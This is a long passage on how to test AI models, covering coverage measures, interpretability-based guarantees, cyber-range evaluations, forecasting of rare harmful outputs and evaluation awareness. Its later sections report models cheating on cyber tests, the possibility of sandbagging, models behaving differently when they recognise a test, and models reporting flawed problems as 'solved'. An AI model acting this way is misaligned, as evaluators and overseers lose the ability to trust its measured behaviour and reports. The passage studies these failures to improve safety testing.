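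*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, estimated from other benchmark scores, with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-style estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison mixes different tasks and ways of measuring, so it doesn't show that METR's results are wrong for METR's tasks. But it does mean a company has to measure success on its own work, because it can't tell from METR's chart how long a task it can safely hand over.

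## What can evidence from inside the model add?

Measuring success on more and larger tasks doesn't show how a model does them. Software engineers can look inside a program by recording which parts of its code their tests have run. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that run in at least one test, and *branch coverage* is the share of the possible outcomes of its if-then choices that occur in at least one test. Low coverage is a clear warning, because code that never ran could contain any fault. High coverage is weaker evidence, because tests can miss faults in code they run. The five body-mass cases took every path through their program and still missed its wrong threshold.

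Code coverage reveals very little about a neural network because the network runs nearly the same code on every input, and only the numbers change. *DeepXplore* (2017) found that ten random inputs ran all the code of each network it examined, and proposed counting the neurons that test inputs activate instead.

### Counting active neurons

A *neuron* is a unit that combines numbers from other units into one output. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. If a test set pushes four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75, coverage is 67 per cent at the first threshold and 17 per cent at the second. In the *DeepXplore* comparison, the inputs that ran all the code had neuron coverage below 34 per cent.

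Full coverage can still be easy to reach. *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random images of handwritten digits, with small adjustments, were enough.

A deeper problem is that neuron coverage counts only the parts a model has, so it can't detect a missing one. Suppose a network that adds numbers has, for each column, one neuron that is active when the digits sum to 9 and another that is active when a carry arrives. A few sums with short carries would activate all of these neurons without ever sending a carry through three columns in a row. The short-carry model could therefore reach full neuron coverage and pass every test, despite lacking the part it needs for longer carries.

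In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether raising neuron coverage makes a test set better at finding faults. They took two standard methods for making *adversarial* images, which are ordinary images altered slightly so that a network misreads them, and added a term that rewards activity spread over more neurons. This produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks that read digits, recognise objects or steer a car. Of 64 results relating coverage to how often the networks misread the images, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

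That experiment covers only one kind of fault, but other experiments gave similar results. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of different test subsets with the number of faults each exposed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found a positive correlation, but for coverage of selected "critical pathways" through a network, not of all its neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues point out that researchers have raised the same doubts about code coverage in ordinary software.

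### Coverage measures for language models

Later measures track more than whether a neuron is active. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures how widely neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that Neural Coverage can fall when a tester adds tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger test set can't be worse at finding faults.

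Yuan and colleagues suggested ignoring any input that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the inputs. With the values +5, −5, +10 and −10, the final score is 62.5 if +5 and −5 come first and 100 if +10 and −10 come first. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42 per cent. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

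In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They began with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that it still got right or 5,000 that it now got wrong. A measure that tracks faults should rise much more in the second case, but the average difference was only about 0.3 percentage points. In GPT-type models, for example, the number of neurons pushed above their highest output in training is the basis of one measure, which rose by 21.8 points with the texts the model got right and 22.6 with those it got wrong. The measures mostly responded to new text, whether or not it exposed an error.

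Neuron counts did better as measures of variety. They were correctly higher for more widely spread test sets in 26 of 33 comparisons, and for sets with a better balance of categories in 30 of 33. They can therefore help a tester notice a repetitive test set. These models are old and small by late-2026 standards, but the result gives no reason to expect neuron counts to work better in larger ones.

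Another approach is to count the concepts a test set activates. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, use a small set of sample prompts to find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to the subject under test, then measure how many of them a test set activates. Irrelevant prompts greatly inflated neuron coverage but hardly changed this measure. *Less is Enough* (2026) similarly measures which task-relevant features a data set covers, but to choose training data. Such measures are more useful than neuron coverage because they focus on the subject being tested, but they can't show that a test set misses part of that subject if the sample prompts missed it too.

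### What knowing the algorithm saves

An adequate test set has to expose every rival, so the tester needs fewer instances if the model's mechanism rules some rivals out. The best-studied case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what a small transformer had learned to do.

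The network represents each number as a point on a circle and combines two points into one whose angle is the sum of their angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the right answer. Here k sets how far round the circle each step of 1 moves the point. The network adds the scores for several values of k, which makes the right answer stand out.

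If a network follows this "clock" algorithm exactly, its scores depend only on a + b modulo 59, so testing one pair for each of the 59 possible totals covers all 3,481 pairs. Bernot's uniformity hypothesis also assumes that one member of a class can represent the rest, but here the mechanism gives a reason to believe that assumption.

Some networks learn a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the "pizza" algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers' points and doubles its angle. When the numbers are nearly opposite each other, the halfway point lies close to the centre of the circle and the scores are small, because they are scaled by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. If each step covers 1/59 of the circle, 0 and 29 are nearly opposite and this factor is less than 0.03.

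A tester who knows this would start with the 118 pairs that are 29 or 30 apart, which nobody would pick out from the task alone. Yip and colleagues found that the networks compensate for this weakness with extra points that move round the circle twice as fast.

### Sums from partial rules

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes their method as a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules that each make certain answers more likely. For example, one neuron makes results between 4 and 6 more likely, as well as results that fit a particular pattern of digits. Many such rules combined can determine a total, though no single rule is enough.

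*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. It found parallel paths, one estimating the size of the total and another computing its last digit. Yet when asked how it had added, the model described the school method with carries.

Two partial methods like these can combine into an exact one. If the estimate is always within 4 of the true total, then the true total is the closest number to the estimate that has the right last digit, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart. For 47 + 38, an estimate of 82 and a last digit of 5 give 85. An estimate of 79, which is 6 too low, would give 75, an error of exactly 10.

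A mechanism of this kind would reduce the number of checks needed. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers but only 100 pairs of last digits. Suppose the estimating path rounds each number to the nearest multiple of 5 before adding, so the two rounding errors total at most 4. That leaves 19 rounded values, which make 361 pairs. Someone who could read both paths separately would need 461 checks instead of 8,100, provided that the rest of the model combines the two results correctly and nothing else affects the answer.

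Given how the model actually adds, a tester has reason to look for sums it estimates poorly and for answers that are wrong by 10. A tester who relied on the model's own description of its method would look for lost carries instead.

### Does a bag of heuristics count?

If "general procedure" refers only to the function, any set of heuristics that gives the right answer on every input in the domain counts. If it refers to the mechanism, the heuristics must also form a correct algorithm. The two-path method meets this condition because it has been proved correct when its estimate is accurate enough. Rejecting it because people add differently would be the mechanistic chauvinism that Millière and Rathkopf criticise. A set of rules that covers the domain only because training supplied a rule for each part of it is closer to a compressed table of sums than to an algorithm.

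This difference matters for longer numbers. The last-digit path works for numbers of any length, but an estimate must be accurate to about one part in a billion to come within 4 of a ten-digit total. A model that adds two-digit numbers perfectly in this way would need a more precise estimate or another method to add longer ones.

An abstract representation inside a model may have little effect on its answers, as with the carries that Dalton could read. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave everyday reasoning questions to 142 people and 46 language models. In one question, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the task is to say where Chicago is now. Another question uses a painting instead of Chicago. Turning around changes neither answer, but people were right more often about distant places than nearby objects, and models showed a similar pattern.

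Studdiford and Lupyan found some neurons that responded to the structure of a question and others that responded to its particular content. By disturbing each kind, they showed that the content-sensitive neurons were disproportionately responsible for the match between the models' answers and people's. This explains the models' resemblance to people rather than their accuracy. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 were more accurate than people and answered less like them, so the finding may not describe how the strongest models reach their right answers.

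### Turning explanations into guarantees

An explanation of a mechanism can be wrong or incomplete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore tried to derive guarantees of model performance from explanations. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower, and then copy what they attend to. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 39, the 40 gets about 53 per cent of the attention. According to this explanation, near-ties are the hardest cases.

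Each proof consists of a computation on the network's weights that gives a minimum accuracy, and an argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. The simplest computation runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. The others use the explanation to avoid most of that work, but they have to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
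|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's three parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the proof | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, partly because it only has to consider sequences with at most three different numbers. It guarantees only that the failure rate is at most 4.7 per cent, while the true rate is below 0.1 per cent. Testing 63 fresh random inputs without finding an error would rule out a rate above 4.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The proof gives certainty, but certainty would be most valuable for failure rates too low to measure by testing, and this guarantee is far too loose for that.

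Gross and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to "structureless errors", small deviations from the explained algorithm that follow no pattern they could describe. These errors have little effect in practice, but a proof has to assume that they all combine in the worst possible way. The worst-case error grows quickly as the errors pass from one part of the network to the next.

Later work applied the method to harder cases. Yip and colleagues showed that each neuron in the main layer of a pizza network acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. That area supplies the doubled angle the algorithm needs. This let them calculate an upper limit on the layer's error from its weights, without testing every pair of numbers.

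In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Earlier researchers had published two different explanations of such networks, neither complete enough to yield a useful guarantee of accuracy. With a fuller explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, in a third of the time needed to try every input. The time saved hardly matters with only 14,400 possible inputs. More importantly, attempting a proof exposed gaps in explanations that had seemed convincing.

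### From small networks to whole models

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a subset of a network's components that reproduces it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy example of a circuit with unnecessary parts that are easy to miss. Three components carry the bits x, y and y, and the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of y cancel, so the output always equals x. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so all three look essential, but removing both copies of y leaves a circuit that still works. They also developed methods that rule out various kinds of unnecessary parts and prove that a circuit matches the network over a continuous range of inputs. They demonstrated these methods on image networks, not language models.

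To study the inside of a language model, researchers usually train a second network as a more readable stand-in for part of it. A common kind is the *sparse autoencoder*, which represents a layer's activity as a short list of active features that people can label. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested how stable these features are in five small open models. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the main features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense.

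Replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place, on average across GPT-2's layers, and rephrasing the whole sentence could leave only about 5. Gemma 2 2B kept about 14 after rephrasing. Some of this instability comes from the models themselves, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the single-word replacements.

Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from the layer it represents, which they believe are the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models. Special training reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, they could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature would survive a change of wording. The largest model they studied has only about two billion parameters, but their verification tools can't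 yet handle a whole model, so they had to analyse each layer separately.

Rare behaviour is particularly hard to explain this way. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably if the concept seldom occurs in its training data. The long carries that the short-carry model loses are rare in random sums. Someone who wanted a feature for them would probably have to add many more to the autoencoder's training data, and so would have to suspect the fault before looking inside the model.

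## How far do these methods carry over to safety tests?

Governments and developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make a poison. These tests can support two kinds of claim. An *existence claim* is that a model can do something or sometimes does it, and one genuine case proves it. An *absence claim* is that a model can't do something or never does it. No number of tests that find nothing can prove an absence claim, just as a thousand correct sums don't prove that a model can add any two numbers.

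### One success on one network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network so far, in every completed run and without human help. Unlike some earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weak route that the designers planted for models to find.

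Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

The test conditions limit what this proves. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, and that it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who has already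 gained some access to the network.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over this network under these conditions. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, they show with 95 per cent confidence that it succeeds at least 78 per cent of the time. But the runs tested only one network. Even if AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from all company networks, a success on it would show with the same confidence only that the model can take over more than 5 per cent of them. Real networks may be harder because people defend them, or easier because they are larger and offer more ways in.

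The model must also have succeeded without cheating, which AISI defines as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. In July 2026, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat 12.6 per cent of the time. Someone therefore has to read the record of a successful run before counting it as proof of the capability.

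### Why a failure proves less

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that it can't take over Zero Energy. Thesis9 notes that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Testers call the work of getting a model to perform at its best *elicitation*, and weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable. AISI has found that raising the limit on a model's computation changes its measured capability and how fast the leading models seem to be improving.

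Chance also affects test results. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an easier AISI network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a 30 per cent success rate will usually fail a single attempt, and a tester needs nine attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

Recording how far a model got is more informative than recording only that it failed. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 but never reached the end. A model that gets halfway may need only a larger budget or a better tool to finish, so it would be rash to treat it like one that can't complete the first step.

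A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. More time and better prompts may not reveal what such a model can do. The tester needs a separate way to detect sandbagging, and evidence that it works on models known to sandbag.

### Claims that something never happens

The domain of ten-digit sums is easy to define, but nobody can list all the requests that users might make, let alone give each a probability. Some users also choose their requests to make a model fail, whereas nobody chooses the sums in a company's accounts for that purpose. Once one user finds a request that works, others can repeat it, so a failure that was rare in a random sample may become common in use.

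The tolerable rate of harm may also be very low. If a model answers a billion requests a day and gives dangerous help in one of every million, it gives a thousand dangerous answers a day. Ruling out this rate would take about three million test requests without a dangerous answer, whereas safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to bridge this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by measuring each test request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a harmful answer. A request that gets a harmless answer on one try might still get a harmful one once in every ten thousand tries. Researchers can measure this probability by sampling many answers or, with much less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

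Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n requests. Jones and colleagues assume that, for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten riskiest requests in the test and then calculate Q(n) for a much larger n. Suppose −ln Q(n) is 16 for n = 100 and 8 for n = 1,000. It then halves with every tenfold increase:

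| Number of requests (n) | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% |

If the model answers each request once, a test of 1,000 requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer. With 100,000 requests the chance is about 60 per cent, and with a million a harmful answer is almost certain. An ordinary test would therefore probably find nothing, even though its riskiest requests already contain evidence of the risk.

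Jones and colleagues had a model write many requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests in a simulated deployment. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. This rose to 86 per cent with 900 requests in the test and 90,000 in the simulated deployment.

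Some of the other forecasts were badly wrong. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a typical factor of more than 3,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

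They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They varied the *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a model to set it up for a particular job. When no prompt in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, the method's forecast of the highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The method therefore had only a small advantage in the cases where a forecast was most needed.

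The formula comes from extreme value theory, which proves that under fairly general conditions the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, and ten requests can't show whether that pattern continues far beyond the test. Their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold increase.

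The method can't predict a failure that has zero probability on every test input. The short-carry model's chance of error is 0 on most sums and 1 on sums with a long carry. If a test contained no long carries, every elicitation probability would be zero and there would be no trend to extend. The same would be true of a model that misbehaved only after a particular phrase, if the test didn't include that phrase.

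The forecasts also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt their requests to the model, in which case later requests would differ from the test requests in kind as well as in number.

### Looking for a rare output

Jones and colleagues name a 2024 paper by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center as the closest earlier work. Wu and Hilton estimate how often a particular rare token is a language model's most probable next token, for prompts drawn from an artificial distribution. One of their approaches is *importance sampling*, which draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare token and then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

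Addition shows how the correction works. Suppose a model fails only when a carry has to pass through nine columns, which happens in one random ten-digit sum in 2.25 billion. A tester can draw sums in which every column except the units has a 90 per cent chance of adding up to 9. The model fails on about 17 per cent of these. Each failing sum is about 392 million times as likely to be drawn this way as at random, so dividing 17 per cent by 392 million gives the failure rate on random sums, one in 2.25 billion. A thousand of the tester's sums would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 14 per cent of its true value.

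Importance sampling requires the tester to know which inputs to favour, so Wu and Hilton searched for them automatically. They compared this method with fitting a distribution to the model's internal scores and extending it to the rare output. On small transformers, importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain random sampling. But correcting for the favoured inputs requires the exact probability of each input, which nobody has for the requests a deployed model will receive.

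### When a model can recognise a test

All these estimates depend on the model treating a test request like a real one. We can express this condition as a metamorphic relation. If we add or remove signs of testing and leave the request otherwise unchanged, the model should be just as likely to cause harm as before. If the relation fails, even a million tests without harm are weak evidence about how the model will behave in deployment. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use *evaluation awareness*.

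*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest.

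These scores depend on which records are compared and how the model is questioned. Every model judged records written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those written by other models. If the real records came mostly from Claude and the test records from another model, a high score might only show that the judge recognised Claude's style. Questions that brought out one model's awareness sometimes worked badly on another, so a low score may reflect a poorly suited question rather than a lack of awareness.

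Developers often measure how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's safety report on the model, in which such mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. They also cite Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, which found such mentions in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in tests for scheming.

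A count of this kind needs to be compared with one from real use, because a model may also suspect a test when there isn't one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in real traffic. The exception was a test of attempts to get around its safeguards. The report acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts by the model's internal activity.

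The evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does is mixed. Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its awareness of being tested. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. This is direct evidence that the model's behaviour isn't invariant to whether it recognises a test, though altering its internal activity could also affect its behaviour in other ways.

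Other experiments found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which adding or removing remarks about being tested hardly changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models. But a model may still be aware of a test when the remarks are removed, and the same paper cites evidence that knowledge of tests picked up in training may make models behave more safely without any remark. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than one percentage point between how often they complied with requests when they seemed to be observed and when they didn't. Even a one-point gap would mean a difference of 10,000 answers in a million requests for dangerous help.

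### Matched scenarios

A tester can check the invariant directly by writing a realistic and an artificial version of the same scenario. Suppose a model checking a company's accounts finds a suspicious payment. In the artificial version, the firms are called Company A and Company B, and the files are in a folder named "test". In the realistic version, the names, dates and clutter resemble those of a real company. If the model reports the payment in the artificial version but conceals it in the realistic one, its good behaviour in ordinary tests is poor evidence of how it will behave in use.

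A test can also overstate the danger if a model misbehaves in an obvious simulation because it expects no consequences. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of realistic scenarios and never in artificial ones, the tester needs about 300 pairs of scenarios for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one difference. Finding no difference in a few dozen pairs is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in both.

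A model may suspect it is being tested because the task seems unlikely or because the environment looks artificial. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates these causes by comparing the model's suspicion on tasks from real deployment with its suspicion in the test. It argues that suspicion caused by the task does little damage if the model will meet the same tasks in use, because it will be just as suspicious there. This argument is reasonable for common tasks, but it helps less with a dangerous situation that the model hasn't yet met outside a test.

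Removing every clue from the environment is difficult. AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated test system and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the research.

### An impossible problem and its solvable twin

Matched pairs can also separate noticing a problem from acting on it. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a solvable problem and a version in which a changed number or assumption made the situation physically impossible. Two independent solution methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million.

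In one pair of problems, a loaded beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't hold it down. The left end must lift by 3.49 millimetres. A gauge shows this lift in the solvable version, but in the impossible version it shows that the end has moved down by 2.84 millimetres. The model had to end its reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", with no warning in the prompt that the problem might be flawed.

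Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 each rejected between 23 and 28 of the 30 impossible problems. In 11 of their 12 misses, the model pointed out the flaw and solved a corrected problem, but still reported the original as solved. The correction would be clear to an engineer who read the whole reply, but not to a program that read only the status. Eight of the 12 misses came from the beam problems, where ignoring a faulty gauge is a natural repair, so these results don't show how common this behaviour is in other kinds of problem.

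The solvable twin also shows whether a model rejects problems for reasons other than a flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand. The other models named the real flaw in nearly all their rejections.

Models of similar skill also differed in how often they rejected impossible problems. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and Opus 4.8 rejected only 7. On a separate set of 25 valid problems, Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16, so a test of accuracy alone would have ranked Opus 4.8 higher.

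Newer versions seemed to be better at rejection. On the 21 pairs set aside for the main comparison, Opus 5 rejected 15 impossible problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, and the reverse happened once. Sonnet 5.5 beat Sonnet 5 by 18 to 0. About a day later, Yang and Wang began a second round with the same prompts, and also tried a format in which the model could answer "flawed" and had to name the defect:

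| Model | Impossible problems rejected at first | Rejected in the retest | Rejected with the "flawed" option | Solvable twins solved in the retest, without and with that option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 23, 26 and 29 of 30 in three runs | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 and 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 and 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28, 29 and 28 of 30 in three runs | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 and 25 |
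| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 and 7 (of 16) |

The difference between the Opus versions almost disappeared. The difference between the Sonnet versions remained, at 9 to 0, although a usage limit left only 10 of the 21 pairs to compare. On the seven pairs where both Sonnet models replied, the score was 6 to 0, but that is too few pairs for the result to be statistically significant.

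If neither Opus version were better, a split as uneven as 15 to 1 would occur only about once in 2,000 tests. That calculation allows for luck in the choice of problems, but not for changes in the model's behaviour from one day to the next. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company had changed Opus 5 or the model varies more than its first three runs suggested. Either explanation would mean that a safety test needs results from more than one day.

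The results with the "flawed" option show that many of the earlier misses weren't due to an inability to detect the flaw. But adding the option also led three of the four models to solve fewer of the valid problems. For Sonnet 5.5, this loss slightly outweighed the gain, as it handled both members of a pair correctly 26 times without the option and 25 times with it.

### What a safety case can claim

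A *safety case*, as AISI defines it, is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. Test results can support parts of such an argument, but each also needs an assumption that the tests don't establish:

| Claim | Supporting result | What the developer still has to argue |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't take over a hardened network | Repeated failures with large budgets and the best available tools | Nobody will get better performance out of it |
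| It answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests harmfully | 3,000 fresh requests with no harmful answer | Future requests will be similar, and the model doesn't behave better in tests |
| It answers fewer than one in a million harmfully | A forecast from the riskiest test requests | The trend continues far beyond the test |
| It behaves the same in tests and in use | Many matched pairs with no difference | The realistic versions contain no clue that the model recognises |

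In 2024, AISI published a template for arguments of the first kind, known as *inability* arguments. They are attractive because a model that can't carry out an attack is safe in that respect even if it ignores its instructions. Developers can't use them once a model succeeds at the attack, and may have to give them up earlier. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A safety case therefore can't rely on Astra lacking that capability, even though OpenAI's statement doesn't prove that Astra has it.

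Under OpenAI's definition, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models, mainly because of the second criterion.

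The results look less dramatic in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware. It succeeded on 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, but solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Exploiting real products is a different task from taking over one simulated network, so the two evaluations don't contradict each other. But they would lead to different answers about whether the model can defeat hardened targets, so a safety case has to specify the targets, the starting access and the defences.

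The argument also needs a date, because an argument written in April 2026 that no model could take over a hardened network unaided would have failed by November.
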